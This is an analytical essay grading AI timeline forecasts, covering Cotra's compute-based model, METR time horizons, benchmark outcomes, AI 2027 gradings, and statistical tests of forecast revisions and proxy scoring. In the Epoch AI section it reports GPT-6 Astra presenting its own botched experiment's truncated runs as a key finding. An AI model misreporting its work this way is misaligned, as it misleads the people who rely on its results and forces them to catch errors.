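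*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* pointed out in 2022 that her model used single numbers for price, spending and algorithmic progress, so uncertainty about them never widened the final curve. Suppose she had instead given algorithmic progress a 25% chance of being 3× a year and a 75% chance of being 1.3×, with computation growing at 1.8×. A transformative model that needed twelve more orders of magnitude would then have had a 25% chance of being affordable by about 2036, rather than no chance with progress fixed at 1.3×.

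## Benchmarks and other capability milestones

Most people judge AI timelines by what AI can do, such as passing exams, writing software and proving theorems. The 2020–2021 reports predicted little of this. Davidson's method has no term for AI that falls short of human level, so it counts a year in which AI proves famous theorems as a failure, the same as a year in which nothing happens. Cotra's model goes from computation to a transformative model with no benchmarks in between.

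Her model contains one quantity that sounds like a capability milestone, the effective horizon length, H. It measures how long a model in training goes without feedback, whereas METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks that a finished model can complete. The two can differ greatly, just as a student who gets feedback only on single paragraphs may still learn to write a book.

Cotra's dates depend a lot on whether AI can learn like that student. If effective compute grows from GPT-3's level at her long-run rate of 2.4× a year, it reaches her short-horizon median (10^31 FLOP) around 2040 and her medium-horizon median (3×10^34 FLOP) around 2049.

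Recent models are some evidence for the short horizon. They complete software tasks that take people many hours, and the largest known training run of 2025 used about 5×10^26 FLOP. If a 2026 model used ten times as much, and algorithms have become 700 times as efficient since 2020, its training would be equivalent to 3.5×10^30 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is about four orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon median, so AI can do at least some day-long tasks with far less training than the medium-horizon anchor assumes. But a transformative model must do much more than write software, and a computer can't check a business strategy overnight the way it can check a program.

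### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. An AI then makes six attempts at every task, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

Pr(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

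Here h is the 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when t = h. The constant β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β = 1 and a sixteenth if β = 0.5.

*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled about every four months since. The more recent rate is about an eightfold increase each year.

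The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers a computer can check. One of the original study's main authors, writing for METR (2026), estimates that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee.

### Why long tasks break the ruler

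METR's suite had only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, and METR (2026) notes that none was longer than 30 hours. Once a model solves most of the long tasks, few are left to measure further improvement. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. Understanding AI reports that METR's staff warned against taking the figure too literally. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

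The human times are also less certain for long tasks, because METR has no measured times for most of them and relies on experts' guesses. If those guesses are consistently too high or too low, the recent acceleration will look larger or smaller than it was.

The curve is another source of error, because it assumes that every tenfold increase in task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed that assumption, using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. A small improvement in a model can therefore raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one. His estimates also did better under proper scoring rules on held-out data.

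More tasks and better curves would help with all of this, but they wouldn't settle what counts as a very long task. METR would count solving a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra suspects that many months-long software projects are also bundles of shorter tasks, each taking a few weeks. If so, an AI that reliably manages 80 hours of work could make progress on projects of almost any size, with some copies acting as managers and others as workers. She doubts this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Still, if projects can be divided this way, an AI's time horizon could go from weeks to years without the AI becoming much more capable.

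METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. METR's original study had extended the older, slower trend to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the faster trend would reach 167 hours in mid-2027.

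### A forecast withdrawn after six weeks

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, and she raised this to a median of 24 because recent progress might be faster. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40.

Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of 12 hours in February. Cotra didn't take the figure literally, but the model solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 METR software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. She no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours.

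It is now less clear which forecast was better. A result of one working week, or about 40 hours, would fall at the 80th percentile of the January forecast she withdrew. That forecast would then be low but not badly wrong, and its replacement would be too high.

The year-end measurement can do little to settle which of Cotra's two forecasts was better. The percentiles in her withdrawn January forecast fit a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. She gave no range for the replacement, so suppose it has a median of 100 hours and the same width. As a rough score, a year-end horizon of 40 hours would then be 2.4 times as likely under the withdrawn forecast as under the replacement, while 60 hours would be 2.4 times as likely under the replacement. METR's usual error is a factor of two in each direction, which is too large to reliably distinguish 40 hours from 60. The November suite also contains different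 tasks from the one Cotra had in mind.

Her reasons for the change were sound, and people who cite it as an admission of error should also report the final number.

### Benchmarks that fell years early

Other forecasters missed by much more. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with what happened. Some of the forecasts came from LEAP, a panel he belongs to that collects AI forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public.

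| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, most others lower | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd 23%, others lower on average | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most 3 hours, Todd 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most 4% | 5.7% |
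| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. Todd expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it came close to that score more than three years early.

He gives two reasons for his errors. He couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the scale of benchmark scores. On a hard benchmark, a jump from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a low score looks further from a high one than it is.

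Mathematics produced the largest miss. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences, the median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and that in September it seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, about 28 years before the survey's median date. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. If the solution holds, his log penalty is 2.7, and anyone who had said 50% would have a likelihood ratio of 7 to 1 over him.

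He had thought there might be a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. These results count strongly against that view, at least in mathematics, where a computer can often check an argument.

The timing of Todd's review exaggerates the pattern somewhat. The best score on a benchmark never goes down, so a grader in October can already know that a forecast for December was too low, but not that it was too high. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 was still open and may turn out too high. But the FrontierMath forecasts would have been far too low whenever they were graded.

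Forecasters sometimes overestimate benchmark progress. In a survey about 2025, respondents expected the best AI score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, to reach 88% by the end of the year. It reached 81%. The same respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economy-wide output or employment by now.

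### Was AI 2027 too fast or too slow?

The grading of *AI 2027* shows how much a verdict can depend on what is measured. Lifland and Kokotajlo converted each numerical prediction for 2025 into a pace of progress, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. They averaged the paces within categories, such as computation or revenue, and then averaged the category results.

| Measure | Graded in | Result against the scenario |
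|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | February 2026 | Rose 2.5 points from 72%, where the scenario had 13 |
| OpenAI's revenue, end of 2025 | February 2026 | $20 billion a year, where the scenario had $18 billion |
| 80% time horizon, against the graph first published | February 2026 | 0.66 of the pace |
| 80% time horizon, against a corrected curve | February 2026 | 1.04 of the pace |
| All numbers, averaged by category | February 2026 | 0.58 to 0.66 |
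| All numbers, averaged one by one | February 2026 | 0.75 (mean) or 0.84 (median) |
| All numbers, revised list | August 2026 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Largest AI company's revenue, September 2026 | October 2026 | About $65 billion a year, where the scenario had $38 billion |
| Speed-up of AI progress due to AI | November 2026 | Five months ahead |

The headline figure of 65% could therefore have been 84% with the same data. Lifland and Kokotajlo reasonably chose to average by category because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computation, which they consider a less direct sign of progress than capabilities.

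The rise to about 75% by the summer of 2026 partly reflects a change in the list of predictions. The AI Futures Project had removed old ones, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the SWE-bench Verified forecast had been badly wrong. The scenario's Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027 if the pace is 75%, but in early 2028 if it is 60%.

In the earlier gradings, AI's contribution to research was well behind schedule, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. In November, Lifland and colleagues put it ahead of schedule, based on METR's study of Anthropic. AI presumably did improve in the three months between, but much of the reversal came from switching to a different estimate of AI's contribution, which nobody observes directly.

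A grader can call *AI 2027* too aggressive by citing the coding benchmark or too cautious by citing revenue. An honest grader would have to choose the measure before seeing the results and explain why it matters for the event at the end of the scenario.

### When the work has no answer key

To find out whether AI could do its staff's jobs, Epoch AI tested six models on eleven realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards that Epoch AI applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average.

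Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of that work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to finish, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A person has to catch a mistake like that, which uses up some of the time the AI saved.

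Newer models still did not meet the employee standard in November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard.

Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks run ahead because their designers often aim them at the edge of what AI can do rather than at what a job requires, designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for them. METR's November results fit this explanation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models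 were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Even on software, a company can't necessarily hand over a week's work to an AI with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. Wiblin cites METR's rule of thumb that an AI always succeeds on about a third of tasks at its horizon, sometimes succeeds on another third and never succeeds on the rest. METR's human testers also start without knowing the code. Wiblin thinks an employee who knows it well might need as little as a tenth of the time in some cases, or four hours for a 40-hour task.

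Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample, and the pass mark does not show progress below it. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that work. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete paid freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. The best agent completed 2.5% of them in 2025, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* finds that the newest models complete substantially more.

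Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than any benchmark, since businesses are unlikely to spend tens of billions of dollars on something useless. But $100 billion a year is about a thousandth of world output, so even if customers get several times the value they pay for, the effect would be far too small to meet Cotra's growth criterion.

Researchers can also measure usefulness directly. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight hours to make a training program run faster and randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study covered only one task, of a kind that suits AI, but it measured hours of human work, which is much closer to economic growth than a test score is.

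### What a missed benchmark is worth

The largest misses are on tasks that a computer can check. AI companies found that models improve quickly when they practise on such tasks, and forecasters didn't know how long that would continue. A forecaster who expected it to stop too soon would underestimate FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizon together, so the three misses are largely one failure.

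Suppose the fast progress on checkable tasks had a 50% chance if TAI arrives by 2036 and a 25% chance if it doesn't. These numbers are invented, but a much larger ratio would be hard to justify because so much of the economy consists of work that is harder to check. A forecaster who began with Cotra's 18% for 2036 should then move to 31%. If she wrongly treated five benchmarks as independent pieces of evidence, each of the same strength, she would move to 88%.

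By contrast, models' lack of success on messy work slightly lowers the probability of TAI by 2036. If models had an 80% chance of still failing Epoch AI's staff test in 2026 given that TAI arrives by 2036, and a 95% chance given that it doesn't, the probability falls from 31% to 27%.

Even these modest changes assume a known link between the measurement and the final event. The AI Futures Project's model has a setting for how much easier each doubling of the time horizon becomes. METR's author notes that plausible values of that setting put the arrival of the Automated Coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050. The time horizon an Automated Coder needs is also uncertain. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of that horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. An Automated Coder would also still be some way short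 of a tenfold increase in economic growth.

With the same invented numbers, the probability of the fast progress is 29.5% under Cotra's best guess and 36% under her aggressive version, which puts the chance of TAI by 2036 at 45%. The likelihood ratio favours the aggressive version by only 1.2 to 1. A panel member who forecast 32% on FrontierMath deserves a poor score for that forecast, but a long-range TAI forecast should lose very little for the same surprise.

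## What forecasters' revisions show

When AI progress surprises forecasters, they change their numbers. Other people treat the change as a verdict on the old forecast, but the change alone doesn't show that the old forecast was wrong or that the forecaster follows the evidence. For example, Cotra's own probability of TAI by 2036 was about 15% in 2020, and she raised it to 35% in August 2022.

### A revision nobody could have predicted

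A rational forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities she might hold later, each weighted by how likely she thinks it is:

p(today) = E[p(later)]

If a forecaster expects her probability to average 30% next year, she already has reason to say 30% now. Her current forecast should therefore equal the average she expects it to have later. Mathematicians call a series with this property a *martingale*.

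The rule is about the average, so a forecaster may still know which direction her number is more likely to move. Cotra's best-guess model gave TAI 18% by 2036, which puts 6.75% before the end of 2026 if the probability is spread evenly. If she learned nothing in those six years except whether TAI had arrived, she would have a 6.75% chance of ending at 100%, and otherwise she would drop to about 12%, since (18 − 6.75)/(100 − 6.75) = 0.12. In 2020 she could therefore have been 93% confident that her number would fall. The average is still 18%, because the small chance of a jump to 100% balances the likely decline.

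Large moves can also be ordinary. Suppose a forecaster at 15% expects new evidence to move her to either 35% or 5%. The rule requires her to give the rise a one-in-three chance, because 1/3 × 35 + 2/3 × 5 = 15. A move to 35% would more than double her probability and still be consistent with the rule.

A rational forecaster who starts at a probability of p has at most a p/q chance of ever reaching q or higher. For a rise from 15% to 35%, the limit is 43%. Even a rise from 15% to certainty should happen 15% of the time, because that is what a 15% forecast means. No rise from 15% can therefore meet the usual 5% standard for ruling out chance.

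### What moved Cotra in 2022

| | 2020 | August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| TAI by 2036 | about 15% | about 35% |
| TAI by 2050 | about 50% | about 60% |
| Median | about 2050 | about 2040 |

The 18% often quoted as the 2020 forecast for 2036 is the output of the best-guess model, so it isn't directly comparable with the later 35%, which is Cotra's own estimate. She used her own 2020 estimate of 15% when she calculated the size of her update. Her odds for 2036 went from 15:85 to 35:65, a likelihood ratio of about 3. For 2050 the ratio was only 1.5.

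She attributed the change to observations and to "logical updates from thinking more". Her list of reasons, in rough order of importance, starts with the logical updates. She had decided that automating AI research might be enough to set off the rest. She also now thought that models could learn to do that research from short tasks, without first learning to pick up new skills as efficiently as people do. And she expected growing investment and partial automation to speed up progress in hardware and algorithms, whereas her 2020 model had simply extrapolated that progress. The observations, that deep learning had not hit a wall and that results on some benchmarks had beaten the forecasts, come further down the list.

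The martingale rule assumes that a forecaster has already drawn every conclusion her information supports. A surprising benchmark result can change her forecast without showing a fault in the earlier one, but an argument she could have made in 2020 shows that her 2020 forecast left something out. Cotra's stated reasons are therefore better evidence against her earlier forecast than the jump from 15% to 35% is. They are also harder to score, because anyone who spends two more years on a problem will find omissions, and Cotra had already listed several of these in the original report as things to improve.

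A lower bar raises the probability of meeting it by a given date, even if AI is expected to progress no faster. Some of the increase in Cotra's probabilities may therefore come from picturing a different event, though she expected the larger transformation to follow soon, so she was not simply forecasting an easier one.

### Revisions that keep going the same way

A longer series allows a better test. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, studied repeated forecasts of one fixed event, such as a given year's growth. He called a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster makes it. Past forecasts are part of that information, so the last revision should not help anyone predict the next one. If r₁ and r₂ are successive revisions, the condition is

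E[r₁ × r₂] = 0

A forecaster who raises her estimate by five points in March, and who usually adds three more the next month, should have added all eight in March.

Nordhaus applied the test to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Fifty of his 51 tests showed a positive correlation, meaning that revisions tended to be followed by others in the same direction. Nordhaus and Durlauf had suggested a reason in an earlier paper, *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (1984). They found that economic forecasters absorbed news slowly, in a pattern consistent with a dislike of large, rapid changes. They also saw possible signs of forecasters drifting towards a consensus.

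In her 2022 update, Cotra described a similar incentive to revise her forecast too little, because a bigger change would make people think worse of her earlier judgement. She also described pressure to shorten her timelines. Most of her friends believed in short timelines, and for two years she had heard constant criticism that hers were too long and very little that they were too short.

Her later statements mostly continue in the same direction. In a forum exchange after the update, she gave roughly a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2031 or 2032, though for a milestone much weaker than TAI. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, from March 2026, Cotra withdrew her January forecast about software tasks.

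Her probabilities for the nearest dates are an exception. In 2022 she gave TAI about a 10% chance of arriving by roughly 2026. In January 2026 she gave a 5% chance that AI better than top human experts would exist by the end of the year, and a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated. These are different events, but one would expect some decline after three and a half years without TAI.

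A handful of revisions about different milestones is weak evidence that Cotra made Nordhaus's error by moving her dates earlier in steps when she should have done it all at once. By comparison, *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts*, a Bank of England paper on British inflation, has seven fixed events, typically with 23 monthly forecasts of each. When forecasts of each event are scarce, *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) recommends pooling across events. Pooling helps much less here because forecasts of automated coding, automated research and TAI share so many assumptions that one surprise moves all three. A grader who pooled them would count that surprise three times.

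### Changing one's mind and becoming more certain

A second test works with probabilities and needs no judgement about what the evidence meant. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the idea that a rational person who changes her mind should on average become more certain. They measure two things:

Movement = the sum of all squared changes in p

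Uncertainty reduction = p(1 − p) at the start, minus p(1 − p) at the end

The quantity p(1 − p) is largest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and is zero at 0% and 100%. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, for any rational forecaster and any kind of evidence, the squared change in her forecast has the same expected value as the fall in p(1 − p). For a single change from p to p′, the first minus the second is (2p − 1)(p − p′). When she makes the forecast, p is known and the expected value of p − p′ is zero, so the expected value of the product is also zero.

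In their example, someone is waiting to see whether two coins both land heads. She starts at 25%, so her initial uncertainty, p(1 − p), is 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, she drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, she rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, equal to her initial uncertainty.

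Here is the same calculation for Cotra's 2022 update:

| Forecast | Change | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036, her own figures | 15% to 35% | 0.040 | −0.100 | 0.140 |
| By 2036, from the model's figure | 18% to 35% | 0.029 | −0.080 | 0.109 |
| By 2050 | 50% to 60% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 |

Cotra became less certain about 2036, but a perfectly rational forecaster would produce her figure one time in three in the earlier example, where the forecast moves from 15% to either 35% or 5%. If the forecast rises, movement minus the drop in uncertainty is 0.14, the same as Cotra's. If it falls, movement is 0.01 and uncertainty drops by 0.08, so the difference is −0.07. The forecast rises a third of the time, so the average difference is 1/3 × 0.14 − 2/3 × 0.07 = 0.

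The row for 2050 is an even better warning. It describes the same update by the same person, but the difference is zero because 2p − 1 is always zero when a forecast starts at 50%. A grader could make Cotra look better by picking 2050 or worse by picking 2036.

A single series can still fail the test if it swings enough. Someone who starts at 50% has an expected total movement of 0.25 by the time she learns the answer. Her total can therefore exceed 5 at most 5% of the time, because otherwise the average would be above 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin tighten this limit from 5 to 2.69 and suspect that the true one is about 1.31. For someone who starts at 15%, the simple version of the argument gives a limit of 0.1275/0.05 = 2.55. Cotra's movement so far is 0.04, and she would need 64 swings of twenty points each to reach that limit.

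A forecaster who barely changes her forecast for ten years may be stubborn, or she may have seen no useful evidence. Augenblick and Rabin show that no statistical test of her forecasts alone can distinguish these explanations.

Changes caused by rounding or a forecaster's mood also count as movement. Cotra said that in 2020 she would have given meaningfully different numbers on different days. Readers of her 2022 update pointed out a strange dip in the probability she assigned to the late 2020s. She gave 10% by about 2026, only five more points by 2030, and then twenty more by 2036. She agreed that the first figure looked a bit too high. Augenblick and Rabin find that modest noise of this kind has little effect on their measure, although very large errors inflate it.

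The test works much better on a large group of forecasters. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters who repeatedly updated their probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events. They found 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction, which means the forecasters revised too much. Nordhaus's economists apparently revised too slowly, so we can't assume which mistake AI forecasters make.

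### Medians that moved both ways

The AI Futures Project has published a much fuller record. The figures below come mainly from its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which covers the years up to January 2026. They are median dates for AGI, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
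|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The April 2026 row applies the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that month. The dates moved earlier again in November 2026, after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

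Both forecasters moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues pointed out in April that they had promised to update in both directions. A change of direction is reassuring by Nordhaus's test, but both revisions still count as movement. Someone whose probability goes from 50% to 35% and back has a movement of 0.045 and is no more certain than when she started.

Kokotajlo also tended to revise his median in the same direction several times in a row. He moved it earlier four times up to 2022, later four times up to January 2026, and then earlier three times. He could have reversed direction ten times and did so twice. If each reversal were decided by a coin toss, there would be two or fewer only about 5% of the time, so this looks like a mild case of Nordhaus's problem. But one of the eleven moves exists only because Lifland, who compiled the record, read "2030" as the middle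 of that year. Without that move, the probability is 9%.

A median date doesn't have to obey the martingale rule. If AGI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, the median is always about six and a half years away, so each year without AGI moves it one year later. Critics sometimes mock a forecast for receding when a correct forecast would have receded too. But this drift can't explain all of Kokotajlo's delay, because his median moved about three and a half years later between January 2025 and January 2026, and under this assumption only one of those years would come from the passage of time.

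A median also makes some changes sound more dramatic than they are. Kokotajlo raised his forecast for 2040 by ten percentage points, from 30% to 40%. Lifland used that revision to reconstruct the 20-year move in the median, from 2070 to 2050.

Averages of dates are no easier to judge. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however erratic, would be very likely under some process. A grader can tell when a probability has moved a lot because probabilities run from 0 to 1, but dates have no fixed scale.

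Newspapers exaggerated the change further by comparing two different statistics. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian and others had compared the most likely year in *AI 2027* with the median of a newer forecast. In a distribution with a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes well before the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had already added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 was their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

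### Grading an old forecast against a new one

Some graders compare the old forecast with what people think now instead of waiting for the event. Astral Codex Ten does this in its review of Cotra's report, concluding that a timeline centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible" because the current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

*Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) formalizes this idea by replacing the missing outcome with a *proxy*, an estimate of the event's probability. If the old forecast is q and the proxy is z, the penalty is (q − z)², which is the Brier score with z in place of the 0 or 1 outcome.

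Witkowski and colleagues prove that the rule is strictly proper if and only if the proxy is unbiased. That means that when the true probability is θ, the proxy may be too high or too low on any one occasion but must average θ. The reason is visible in the expected penalty, where b is the proxy's average error:

E[(q − z)²] = (q − θ − b)² + Var(z)

The variance doesn't depend on the forecaster's answer, so her best answer is θ + b, which is the truth only if the proxy is unbiased. If the proxy is ten points too high, her best answer is also ten points too high.

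Now take 18% and 45%, the probabilities of TAI by 2036 in Cotra's best-guess and aggressive versions.

| Newer forecast for 2036 | Penalty for 18% | Penalty for 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0004 | 0.0625 |
| 30% | 0.0144 | 0.0225 |
| 35% | 0.0289 | 0.0100 |
| 60% | 0.1764 | 0.0225 |

The forecasts of 18% and 45% tie when the newer forecast is halfway between them, at 31.5%. With the log score, where a forecast q gets a penalty of −z ln q − (1 − z) ln(1 − q) and z is the newer forecast, they tie at 30.4%. So 18% scores better unless the newer forecast is above about 30%.

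Cotra's own 2022 figure of 35% is just above the line, so by that proxy her aggressive version was better than her best guess. The penalties differ by 0.019, which is also the expected difference between the final Brier scores if 35% is the right probability. The actual difference will be far larger, and which forecast scores better will depend on whether TAI arrives by 2036. If it does, the best guess will score 0.67 and the aggressive version 0.30. If it doesn't, they will score 0.03 and 0.20.

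The medians in Astral Codex Ten's review range from the late 2020s to 2049. A forecast with a median in the late 2020s gives TAI well over a 50% chance by 2036, which clearly favours the aggressive version. But a median of 2049 is close to Cotra's best guess, which had a median of about 2050 and gave TAI an 18% chance by 2036. Someone at the late end of today's range could therefore still think that 18% was about right.

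The newer forecasts also have to be about the same event. Lifland and colleagues made their August 2026 forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. They also forecast what AI can do, whereas Cotra's definition of TAI depends on how AI would affect economic growth. A 60% chance that AI outperforms top experts by some date, if nobody slows development, might correspond to a much lower chance of TAI by then.

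Even the choice of average can reverse the result. Witkowski and colleagues don't use a panel's plain average m as their proxy. They push it away from 50% with the formula

z = m² / (m² + (1 − m)²)

because this had worked better in earlier forecasting tournaments. A panel average of 35% then becomes a proxy of 22%, and the best guess wins again. For the aggressive version to win, the panel average would have to exceed 40%.

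### Forecasters who read each other

Proxy scores perform well on short-term questions. Witkowski and colleagues tested them on 426 people's forecasts of 98 geopolitical questions and found that the scores predicted who would be accurate on other questions almost as well as ordinary scores did. In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) used proxy scores and four related methods to pick out good forecasters in 14 datasets. Each method improved on existing ways of combining forecasts.

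These successes don't transfer easily to TAI. Wang and colleagues prove that proxy scores rank forecasters correctly when the proxy is unbiased and the number of events becomes very large, but TAI is one event. Several related methods also assume that forecasters' information is independent given the true answer, meaning that if two people are both wrong, they are wrong for unrelated reasons.

AI forecasters are often wrong for the same reasons, because they read and talk to each other. In 2021 Lifland's timelines were roughly the same as Karnofsky's. His median later moved from 2050 to 2038, perhaps partly because he had been digesting Cotra's update, and then to 2035, partly because he was spending time with people who had shorter timelines. Kokotajlo moved to 2028 mainly because an argument by Lifland and a colleague convinced him. In August 2026 he assumed that AI's benefit to programmers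 was doubling every five months, although his reading of the data suggested 3.6 months, because he was partly deferring to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. Cotra thanked Kokotajlo and Davidson for some of the main arguments in her 2022 update. Scott Alexander judged her old date by the current range of forecasts, but he co-wrote *AI 2027*, which helped to set that range.

Forecasters should learn from each other, but their agreement is less informative when they do. Suppose that ten forecasters each have a typical error of 20 percentage points. If their errors are independent, their average has a typical error of about 6 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average's typical error is about 18 points. A panel average of 40% would then be above the 31.5% line by less than half its typical error. Pushing such an average away from 50% would also be hard to justify, since the usual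 reason for doing so is that each person holds a different piece of the evidence.

Mowshowitz describes many people re-evaluating their timelines in November 2026 in response to the same METR study. The study was the biggest single source of Lifland and colleagues' update. If METR overestimated AI's contribution to research at Anthropic, a grader who later surveyed these forecasters would find the same error in many of their forecasts and might mistake their agreement for confirmation.

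A shared error can make the newer forecasts too late as well as too early. In the 18 months that Todd reviewed, most forecasters underestimated progress, superforecasters most of all, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. A grader who used the consensus of early 2025 as a proxy would have rewarded forecasts of slower progress in AI's abilities, shortly before AI improved faster than they predicted.

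## Rival forecasts made at the time

Grading a 2020 forecast against a 2026 one uses six years of news that the forecaster didn't have. A fairer comparison is with other people's forecasts on the same question from about the same time. If nearly all of them expected transformative AI later than she did, she did well with the information available, even if it arrives before her median date.

### Skill depends on the baseline

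Forecasting researchers use the word *skill* for how much better a forecaster does than a simple baseline, such as assuming that nothing will change. A common skill score is

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average penalty) / (baseline's average penalty)

A perfect forecaster gets 1, someone who only matches the baseline gets 0, and someone who does worse gets a negative score.

Cotra's skill score for forecasting training costs depends heavily on the baseline. In 2020 she forecast a record cost of $1 billion for 2025, which was 0.3 orders of magnitude above the estimated cost of Grok 4. A forecast that the record would stay at about $1 million would have been off by 2.7 orders of magnitude, so her skill against a no-change baseline is 1 − 0.3/2.7, or about 0.9. But she had projected a doubling every six months, which she thought was roughly the recent pace. Against a baseline that continues that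 trend, her skill is close to zero.

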